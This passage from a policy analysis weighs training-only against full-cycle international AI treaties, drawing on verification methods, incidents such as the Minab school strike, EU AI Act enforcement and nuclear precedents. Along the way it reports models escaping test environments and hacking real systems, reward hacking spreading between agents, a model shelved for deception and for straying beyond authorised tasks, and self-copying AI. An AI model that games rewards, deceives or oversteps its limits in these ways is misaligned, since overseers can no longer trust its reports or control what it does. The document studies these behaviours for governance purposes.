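| A cap on the number of chips a state may own | Where the chips are |
| A ban on some large training runs | Where the chips are, how much of their work is training, and what that training consists of |
| A ban on some large-scale uses | Where the chips are, how much of their work is inference, and what that inference consists of |
| A duty to serve customers with the model the company claims to use | Whether a sample of replies came from that model |

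Verifying a ban on either training or use requires access to all large sites. The duty in the last row concerns deployment, yet it is easier to verify than a ban on training because inspectors only have to re-run a sample of replies. By doing so, they could confirm that customers were getting the version of a model that had passed a safety test, but they couldn't detect whether the company was secretly running another model elsewhere.

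This weakens the argument that deployment rules would require states to give up much more sovereignty. Once inspectors have access to inference sites, requiring operators to serve only tested models would add little intrusion. Banning particular uses would add much more, because a person or trusted software would have to examine what users ask. Operators would need to store conversations temporarily so that inspectors could check a sample. Baker and colleagues estimate that this storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference, so the main difficulty is confidentiality. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days and letting large customers store their own.

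Even sensors meant only to detect training could reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models, and have reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal routing. An operator would therefore want strict limits on what the sensors record and who receives it.

If the two sides can't agree on monitoring that both trust, they can shut data centres down completely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, four on monitoring devices in or around the chips, and three on re-running declared jobs. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable if everything else fails, since inspectors can verify that a building has no power. Barnett points out that this would also end the economic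 benefits of inference. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. A state that joined a training-only treaty to keep its AI services could lose many of them until the monitoring technology was ready.

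## How much risk a training-only regime would miss

Even if inspectors could verify every training run, a training-only treaty would do nothing about harm from the models it allows. How much this matters depends partly on whether one counts the harm AI has already caused or the harm one should expect. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, so a rare catastrophe can dominate the total even if it has never happened.

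### Harm so far

Most of the documented harm comes from people using AI against other people. Bengio and colleagues describe scammers who clone the voices of executives or relatives to get money, and criminals who use fake images for blackmail. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking into computer systems.

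On the most severe risks, one model outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory protocols, but it is unclear how much that would help someone make a weapon, since they would also need materials and equipment. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, also judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape human control for good. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that this summer models from several leading companies escaped their testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective.

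AI agents have also caused smaller problems in ordinary use. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*.

Nobody has good figures on the total harm. Bengio and colleagues use the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which shows a significant rise since 2021 in monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content. Some of this rise may reflect more press attention, while many victims of fraud and sexual abuse never come forward. Incident counts also don't measure severity, since a fake video and a bombing each count as one incident.

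The monitor's labels can also be unreliable. OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026) calls the bombing of an Iranian school a "clear case" of harm from AI, although AI's role in that strike is disputed. An AI system wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official views.

One can ask of any incident whether it would have turned out differently under each of these rules:

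- **A training cap.** The draft treaty's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect in late 2025, and people may keep using older models.
- **A review at training.** Inspectors examine the data, code and intermediate versions of a large run, and can stop it.
- **A rule on use.** A binding rule limits who may have a model, what they may do with it, or which safeguards it needs.

The training cap would have made little difference to fake sexual images. The model card for the first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, lists 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, that is 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about a sixth of the cap. A review at training might have helped more. In 2023 researchers found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in an open data set that developers had used to train such models. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering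 sexual content out of training data as an increasingly effective barrier. A rule on use, such as the EU's new ban on nudification apps, can reach companies that offer the service but has less effect on someone running open weights at home.

### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The Decoder reported that about 120 children died, a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported more than 170, mostly students.

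In the Iran war, the US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets and weapons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven used Claude, but accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

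The cause of the mistake is disputed too. In March, US officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes reviewers who used outdated information, although newer satellite images showed the school had its own walls and entrance. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share information properly.

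Later reports gave AI a larger role. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of a Bloomberg story, says Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, old images and excessive reliance on Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

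Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026). In July, AP (2026) found no final official account of the strike, and the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

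On any of these accounts, a training cap would probably not have saved the school. The draft treaty would have let the military keep using Maven and any model from before the cap. A review at training would have missed the outdated information, because it was in the military's own files.

A rule on use might have helped, but only if it dealt with what went wrong. David Petraeus, the retired general, also believes that a human made the final decision. If he and Amodei are right, the strike would have satisfied the principle that Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen, that humans should always be involved. A more useful rule would have required a recent image of each site and enough time for someone to look at it. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, and that people may have been unable to keep up. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations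 in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is hard to do at 1,000 targets a day.

Also, better AI might have prevented the strike by finding the analyst's note or comparing old and new images. A cap that froze the technology could prolong some harms of this kind.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In November 2026 Sumer Vaid published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, a study of AI agents that take credit for work they have not properly done. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

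A strict training cap would have prevented the newest of these models, but people could still have put older ones into teams. A review at training could easily have missed the problem, because an inspector who tested one agent at a time would have seen little cheating. The inspector could also test groups, but a customer may later build a team of a size or structure that nobody tested.

Rules on use could require companies to monitor large teams of agents or keep agents from seeing one another's shortcuts. Only requiring a supervisor to reject bad work looks inadequate, because Vaid found that rejecting cheated work gave little protection and that the cheating carried over to new tasks. These experiments show a hazard but don't measure real-world harm. However, swarms have already attacked computer systems outside their task, as in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Testing a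 single model may also be a poor way to predict how a swarm will behave.

### Models that companies held back

Three of the year's most important safety decisions came after the developer had trained the model. In April Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A regulator relying on past trends would therefore have underestimated what the model could do.

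On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. A cap on training could have prevented both models, but it couldn't have distinguished between them the way rules on access and safeguards can.

The second decision came in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is probably the best case for a review at training, because the fault was in the model's own behaviour, and inspectors who tested intermediate versions might have found it earlier. But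 without a rule on internal use, OpenAI could still run the shelved model.

In November, Anthropic announced the third decision, a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson's article quotes Amodei explaining that the company's misuse classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous requests or answers, were not yet good enough. Anthropic could fix this without changing the main model's weights, so even a perfect review of the training run would have missed the problem. The company also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

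Anthropic separately delayed the training of its next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no particular incident prompted it. (Johnson's article applies the six weeks to the release instead.) The training delay gives the company time to improve security and alignment before another model exists, but it does not affect the models already waiting for better classifiers. Anthropic evidently thought it needed to delay both training and release.

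In his essay, Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Loss of control, he says, depends on careful training, how well developers can look inside the model, and their willingness to hold it back. On this view, rules on deployment matter for both dangers.

| Case | Training cap | Review at training | Rule on use |
|---|---|---|---|
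| Fake sexual images | Little effect | Could help, by filtering data | Could help, but less with open weights |
| Minab strike | Probably no effect | Probably no effect | Could help, if it required fresh evidence and enough time |
| Cheating agents | Would leave only older models | Could help, if inspectors tested groups | Could help, by limiting or monitoring teams |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No model | Might find the ability earlier | Would make the restriction binding |
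| GPT-6.1 Astra | No model | Might find the fault earlier | Would make the delay binding and could cover internal use |
| Anthropic's release pause | No new models to release | Would miss weak classifiers | Would make the pause binding |

The last three rows give some support to each side. Supporters of a training-only regime can point out that two companies built models they then considered unfit for general release, and that the public was relying on their judgement. A cap would have removed that reliance, but the organisations in Project Glasswing would have lost a tool for securing their software. A binding rule on release would have let them keep the tool and protected against a less careful company, though the weights would still have existed.

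Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted governments to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Reversing a release is practical when a company runs the model on its own servers, but not after it has published the weights.

### Everyday harm and catastrophe

These cases can't show which regime is better, because none of them was a catastrophe and the main purpose of a training cap is to prevent one. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the comparison depends on the probability of catastrophe.

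Suppose AI causes 10 units of everyday harm a year, and a catastrophe would cause 100,000 units. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% a year, its expected harm is 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 units a year, the same as the everyday harm. Suppose also that a training cap would prevent none of the everyday harm and 90% of the catastrophic risk, with the other 10% coming from models that already exist.

| Annual chance of catastrophe | Expected harm from catastrophe | Everyday harm | Harm the cap prevents | Harm the cap misses |
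|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 90 | 20 of 110 (18%) |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| 0.001% | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.1 of 11 (92%) |

At 0.1%, the cap would prevent nine times as much harm as rules on use, even if those rules ended all everyday harm, so a government that could have only one of the two should choose the cap. At 0.01%, the two would prevent nearly equal amounts of harm. At 0.001%, rules on use would prevent about eleven times as much as the cap, and the cap's economic cost could easily exceed its benefit.

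However, rules on use need not be international. If national law could deal with most everyday harm, a government that believed the bottom row might prefer no treaty to a full-cycle one. The case for international rules on deployment is strongest for harm that crosses borders and for the catastrophic risk that a cap would miss.

We can't tell from experience which row is right. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without a catastrophe. If the annual chance of one were constant at p, the probability of four safe years would be (1 − p)⁴, which falls below 5%, the usual statistical threshold, only when p is above 53%. Four safe years are therefore too few to rule out even a 50% annual risk. Ruling out a 0.1% annual risk would take about 3,000 safe years, and the risk won't stay constant while models keep improving.

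Governments therefore have to rely on judgement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, well above the top row, while a 0.03% risk over the same period is in the bottom row. The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If extinction is ten times worse than the example assumes, the break-even probability falls from 0.01% to 0.001%.

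The 10% share for existing models is also a guess. If that share were 50%, the cap would miss 60 of the 110 units at the highest probability, or 55% instead of 18%. Existing models would account for 50 of those 60 units, five times the everyday harm. If a dangerous model might already exist, the people who most fear catastrophe therefore have the most reason to want controls on deployment.

### When a dangerous model already exists

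A cap on future training doesn't remove a model that a developer has already trained, and deleting the model is hard because its weights are easy to copy and store. The weights of a leading open model take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

Training creates many copies of a model. A one-terabyte model might have 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter takes 8 terabytes of memory, which is the capacity of 100 H100s. A run on 100,000 H100s could therefore hold up to 1,000 copies at once, and developers also save dated versions during training. If a developer tried to erase 1,000 copies, with an independent 99.9% chance of success for each, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

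Even a developer that erased every copy of a model's weights might be unable to prove it to a rival government. Tamper-proof logs would help, but Barnett notes that someone might still recover the weights from physical signals that the chips give off. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer controls the hardware.

Running a surviving copy takes little hardware. A one-terabyte model fits on 13 H100s, and the draft treaty allows 16 outside monitored sites. If someone compressed the weights to half their size, seven H100s in a single server would be enough. The draft would therefore let a small group run a stolen model legally and unobserved.

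This is why Barnett and Scher and colleagues would also control inference once such a model exists. The model might do great damage without any further training, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. It might also do AI research and, as Scher and colleagues warn, find more efficient algorithms that offset the limits on hardware. A government that ignored inference could then lose control of training too.

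What governments can still do depends on how far the weights have spread. The table follows Barnett's account.

| Who has the weights | Possible response | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | Monitor its inference and watch for leaks | A copy may have left before monitoring began |
| A limited group | Intervene before the group passes them on | Nobody can verify that there are no further copies |
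| The public | Monitor even small clusters | There are too many places to run the model |
| An AI system that copies itself to new servers | Shut down large parts of the internet, or disable electronics with electromagnetic pulses | Some data centres have shielding, and the damage to everyone else would be enormous |

Barnett attributes the extreme measures in the last row to a RAND report and doubts that even these measures would be enough. He also notes that some systems able to copy themselves might spread widely without being especially dangerous.

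Supporters of a training-only regime can fairly conclude that prevention is better than any of these responses. But the cap would have to be in place before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, and Barnett himself writes that nobody knows before training a system what capabilities it will have. Negotiators could leave a wide margin for error, as the draft treaty tries to do, but they would have to guess how wide to make it.

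Controls on deployment are most practical in the first row, while one known company holds the weights in a few known data centres. As a small voluntary example, Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train future ones. A treaty could be stricter, requiring outside tests during the wait and continued monitoring if the results were bad. States would need to agree on those powers in advance, because the weights could leave the data centres before states had time to meet.

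## Whether national law can handle deployment

Most uses of AI have nothing to do with catastrophe. Hospitals use models to read scans and banks use them to score loans, and nearly every country already has officials who supervise hospitals and banks. A training-only treaty would leave these uses of AI to those officials. That works if most of the harm stays inside each country and its officials can supervise these uses effectively.

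### What national regulators do well

Regulators of medicines, banks and transport know what can go wrong in their fields, and for most products that knowledge matters more than understanding how a language model works. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. In 2011, long before companies offered chatbots to banks, American bank supervisors told banks that statistical models should be checked by someone other than their developers.

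Local regulators can also act quickly. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. Three weeks later California suspended the company's permits to operate without a driver. The accident happened entirely within one city, so an international inspectorate would have added little.

National control also lets countries experiment. If one country writes a bad rule, the damage is mostly local, and other countries can learn from it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act usually called the Digital Omnibus, keeps some of this freedom. By August 2027, every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new products under supervision before selling them. Each state may also decide whether to allow real-world tests of AI in certain regulated products,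 such as machinery. The same amendment moves most of the AI rules for machinery out of the AI Act and into the EU's machinery law, so even legislators who wanted one law for all AI have accepted separate rules for some products.

### Where governments disagree

China reviews many AI services before the public can use them. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard sets a test for this. The company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It needs another 500 that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. The measures do not cover internal deployment, because they exempt models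 that a company uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and criticised them for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives. An answer that helps a model pass a Chinese government test can therefore count against it in a US one, so no shared release test could satisfy both governments on political subjects.

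Governments are even more protective of their control over military uses. The AI Act excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) keeps that exclusion. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, from the same year, dealt only with non-military systems. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is an exception, but so far it is only a statement of principle.

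States would probably insist on a military exemption in a full-cycle treaty too, so this disagreement is a weak reason to prefer a training-only one. National law protects people least when an army uses AI to choose targets, because those at risk usually live in another country and have no say in the attacker's laws.

### Foreign servers

Civilian deployment crosses borders too, most obviously when someone in Lisbon uses a model on a server in Virginia. Portuguese officials can't inspect that data centre, but the EU can regulate the service. The AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is. It also covers foreign systems if people use their output in the EU, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 2 AI Act*. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine for banned practices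 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in revenue could owe €1.4 billion.

A company with European customers has to take European law seriously, but an anonymous developer with one rented server and no assets in Europe does not. Officials can order internet providers to block the developer's site, though users can often get around this.

The United States has tried to control remote access by limiting what foreign companies can do with American chips in third countries. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export controls did not cover providing cloud computing. A Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced Nvidia chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia, for example. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, traces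 this loophole to the 2009 opinion. BIS (2026) presented its new rule, which took effect on November 19, as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000 (1,000 × 16), so the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

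At 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s would take 39 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10²⁶ FLOP. But at 10% of their theoretical speed, they could produce about 32 million 1,000-token replies a day from the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. The threshold therefore hinders frontier training much more than a medium-sized service, even though it limits computing power in general.

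The rule counts chips together when their data centres work as a single unit. A company could still serve customers from several unconnected sites, since each reply is a separate job. This may be why the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese companies could shift to training at home and running inference overseas, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports.

Few other states could copy this approach, because it works only while foreign data centres depend on chips that Washington controls. It is also imperfectly enforced, and by SemiAnalysis's count more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. American policy also changes often. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China, by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Ten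 months later, BIS tightened the rules on remote access. Another government that relied on American controls for its safety would have had no say in either change.

### Harm to people abroad

Harm can also reach people in other countries who have never used the model. Their government can warn them about cloned voices, make banks delay suspicious payments, and protect its own networks, but it needs another country's help to arrest a fraudster there.

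The largely automated cyberattack made public in November 2025 shows how little the victims' governments can do. The attackers used Anthropic's model to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group and closed the accounts involved. A European government whose companies were among the targets would have had little authority over Anthropic's security and no realistic hope of putting the attackers on trial.

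The developer's home government has more authority but may have too little reason to use it. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs a company $100 million a year and prevents $300 million of harm, spread equally over five countries. The home country avoids $60 million of harm, so requiring the safeguard leaves it $40 million worse off, although the five countries together gain $200 million. If all five countries have such a company and require the safeguard, each pays $100 million and avoids $300 million of harm (5 × $60 million). The harm to other countries is a cross-border externality in Dennis and colleagues' framework, and a treaty is a fairly good remedy for it.

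Incentives are less of a problem for the worst dangers. The US government has a strong reason to stop an American model from helping someone make a pathogen, since the disease would probably spread in the US too. But governments disagree about how likely a model is to give such help, and one that thinks the risk is negligible can accept it even though other countries would also be exposed.

### Companies that move

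A company that dislikes a country's rules can move its offices or servers. This is mostly not a problem for the EU, because its law applies to any company that sells there. A small state has much less leverage. If a developer earns $5 million a year in a country and a local rule would cost $10 million to follow, the developer will probably leave the market, and people there will lose the service or use it unofficially.

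Control over a market also gives a state little power over internal deployment. A company could move its research to a lenient state and use an unreleased model there to help design the next one. It wouldn't be offering that model to European customers, so the EU would have little to withhold until the company wanted to sell a product. That may be too late if the danger comes from automated AI research.

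It is hard to say how many companies would move for this reason. A frontier developer needs power, staff and a great many chips, which rules out most small havens. American export controls narrow the choice further. The November rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

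### Open weights and the ban on nudification apps

A developer's home government could forbid the developer to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are published, other governments can do little except regulate what people do with them. The United States is moving away from such controls. The November rule deleted the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. That classification had never covered published weights.

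Other states are left with rules on products and users. The EU's ban on nudification apps, which create fake intimate images of real people, took effect on December 2, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, treats companies and users differently:

- A company may not sell or offer a system intended to make such material.
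- It also may not offer a more general system if people can predictably and repeatedly make the material with it and the company hasn't taken reasonable precautions.
- A professional user, such as a business, breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

The European Parliament and Council say the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to make such images, so the ban is a rule on deployment. But two of the precautions they suggest, cleaning the data and training the model to refuse, happen during training. A company may have to train its model differently to be allowed to sell it, so a rule on deployment can shape training without anyone inspecting a data centre.

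The ban is weaker against open weights. A company's precautions must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, but only attempts that don't need "significant technical modification". A developer that publishes a model with decent safeguards is probably not liable if somebody retrains the model to remove them. Legislators also expect less of a company that can do less, and give open-source releases as an example. The AI Act does not cover purely personal use, so someone who runs an altered copy for private purposes does not break the ban, though criminal law may still apply.

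National law may be good enough for intimate images. Most people who make them probably use whatever app is easiest, so removing the easy apps could prevent most of the harm. A law that stops 95% of users succeeds if the harm is proportional to the number of users, but fails if a single user with the right model could start an epidemic.

### How the EU divides authority

The EU has already divided control of AI between a central authority and 27 states. The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, which is a product that may use such a model. Article 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the European Commission the sole power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also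 evaluate it and assess the risks.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office could engage with developers informally during that year and compel them only afterwards. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes two kinds. Market surveillance authorities check products already on sale, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Notifying authorities appoint the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale.

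In August 2026, the Digital Omnibus changed how supervision of AI systems is divided between the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The original Article 75, in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, gave the AI Office powers over a system if the same company had developed both the system and its model. The new version makes those powers exclusive and extends them to systems whose model was developed by another company in the same corporate group, and to AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. But it leaves some systems to national authorities even when the model's developer built them. These include systems in regulated products such as medical devices, systems in critical infrastructure, and some used by police and banks.

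| What needs supervision | Before the Omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Commission | Commission |
| A chatbot from the model's own developer | AI Office had powers, though the text did not call them exclusive | AI Office alone |
| A chatbot from a sister company of the developer | National authority | AI Office alone |
| An outside firm's chatbot inside a very large social network | National authority | AI Office alone |
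| A medical device from the model's developer | AI Office had powers, though the text did not call them exclusive | National authority |
| A hiring tool that a small firm builds on someone else's model | National authority | National authority |
| An employer that uses the hiring tool | National authority | National authority |

The EU divides supervision mainly by type of firm rather than between training and deployment. Its AI Office supervises a developer's obligations for its model and, in most cases, how the developer sells its own chatbot. National authorities supervise the many other firms that build on the model or use it. An international agreement might similarly make one body responsible for a handful of developers at every stage and leave almost everyone else to national regulators.

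The division creates delays. If a national authority suspects that an image generator inside a huge social network is breaking the nudification ban, it can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will, and fake images can continue to circulate in the meantime.

National enforcement has been slow as well. Every EU member state had to name its authorities and a contact point by August 2, 2025. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only 8 of the 27. Some states may have chosen one without getting onto the list, but the Omnibus also cites delays in setting up national authorities, along with missing technical standards, as reasons for postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These delays happened even though EU members are mostly rich countries that had already agreed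 on the law.

A treaty body would also lack most of the AI Office's powers. In cases under its exclusive control, the AI Office can enter a company's European premises, copy its records and seal its offices, and national authorities must help if the company resists. A national judge may check that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive, but only the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the AI Office acted legally. A company that refuses to cooperate can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that is up to about €2.7 million a day. The company has a reason to pay because it wants to keep selling in the EU.

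The United States and China do not share a court or a single market, as EU member states do. Either country seems very unlikely to let a foreign official seal the offices of OpenAI or DeepSeek. Most frontier developers are based outside the EU, so few member states gave up control of a national champion when they gave Brussels power over these companies. The AI Office has had these enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how well the arrangement works.

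### Countries with few experts

European states were late, and a small low-income state will find the job even harder. Its regulator would need engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, computers on which to test models, and lawyers who can oppose a very large company. If developers released 20 frontier models a year and 190 states each tested all of them, there would be 3,800 reviews. Most would repeat one another, and there are far too few specialists to do them.

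Shared standards would remove much of this duplication. One competent laboratory could test a model for dangerous abilities, and Ghana or Bolivia could accept its certificate. Their officials could then concentrate on local matters, such as whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice in Twi or Quechua. Shared standards would also give small states some leverage, because a developer willing to leave one small market might not leave forty with the same requirement.

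National law may be enough for ordinary products, but with the most capable models, someone also has to make the developer meet the required standard before release. A small importing state can't do that. The developer's home government has the power to, but may prefer to rely on promises, as the White House did with the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed in September.

The accord could protect people in Ghana as well as people in Ohio, if the companies keep their promises. But Ghana's government is not a party to the accord and could not enforce those promises. The accord also does not bind Chinese developers, whose models Ghanaians can use just as easily.

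Standards also take time. The AI Act became law in August 2024, and the first of its main rules on high-risk systems will now apply more than three years later. A few years of uneven rules would be tolerable for hiring tools, but not for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. People could die because another country regulated such a model laxly, before their own country had staffed a regulator. National law could prevent that only if every state that hosts a leading developer chose to act and kept doing so, and each would want some assurance that the others were doing the same.

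## Where nuclear, aviation, chemical and ozone treaties draw the line

Governments have already divided control of several dangerous technologies between international bodies and national law. Of the main examples, only the ozone treaty draws the line largely between production and use. The others draw it according to particular materials, purposes or minimum standards, and governments have often moved it after something went wrong.

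### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

In 1946 five consultants to the US State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They proposed giving an international authority a monopoly on "dangerous" nuclear activities and leaving "safe" ones to states and companies.

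An activity counted as dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality, and turning it into a weapon. The authority would therefore run uranium mines, plutonium reactors and enrichment plants, which raise the share of uranium-235 in uranium. States could use radioactive tracers in medicine, small research reactors, and power reactors with "denatured" fuel, meaning fuel containing an additive that makes it unsuitable for bombs.

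*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues that inspection alone would fail. If any state could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each one meant to do with the ore. If only an international authority could mine it, any other mine would be a violation, or "red light", whatever its purpose. Similarly, under a compute threshold, inspectors who find a large undeclared training run don't need to ask what the model is for.

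But the plan is a poor precedent for a training-only regime, because it drew the line around whatever was dangerous. Reactors that made plutonium also generated electricity, and the consultants expected international plants to supply about half of all atomic power. An equivalent AI agreement would cover any use of what Barnett calls a catastrophically dangerous model, including some internal deployment.

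The plan does support the argument about sovereignty. The consultants rejected a complete international monopoly because people would find it hard to live under and might stop supporting it. Dean Acheson's committee praised the plan in its covering letter for giving the authority only the activities it had to control.

The consultants also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". They wanted the authority to do its own research, since one that only enforced rules would soon know too little to recognise new dangers. They were right to worry, because in 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which suggests that plutonium is much harder to denature than they had hoped.

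The United States took a version of the plan, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. It included inspections whose findings no Security Council member could veto. According to Time, the Soviet Union objected that inspection was incompatible with national security, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union was also building its own bomb, so a narrower plan might have failed too.

### Nuclear material and reactor safety

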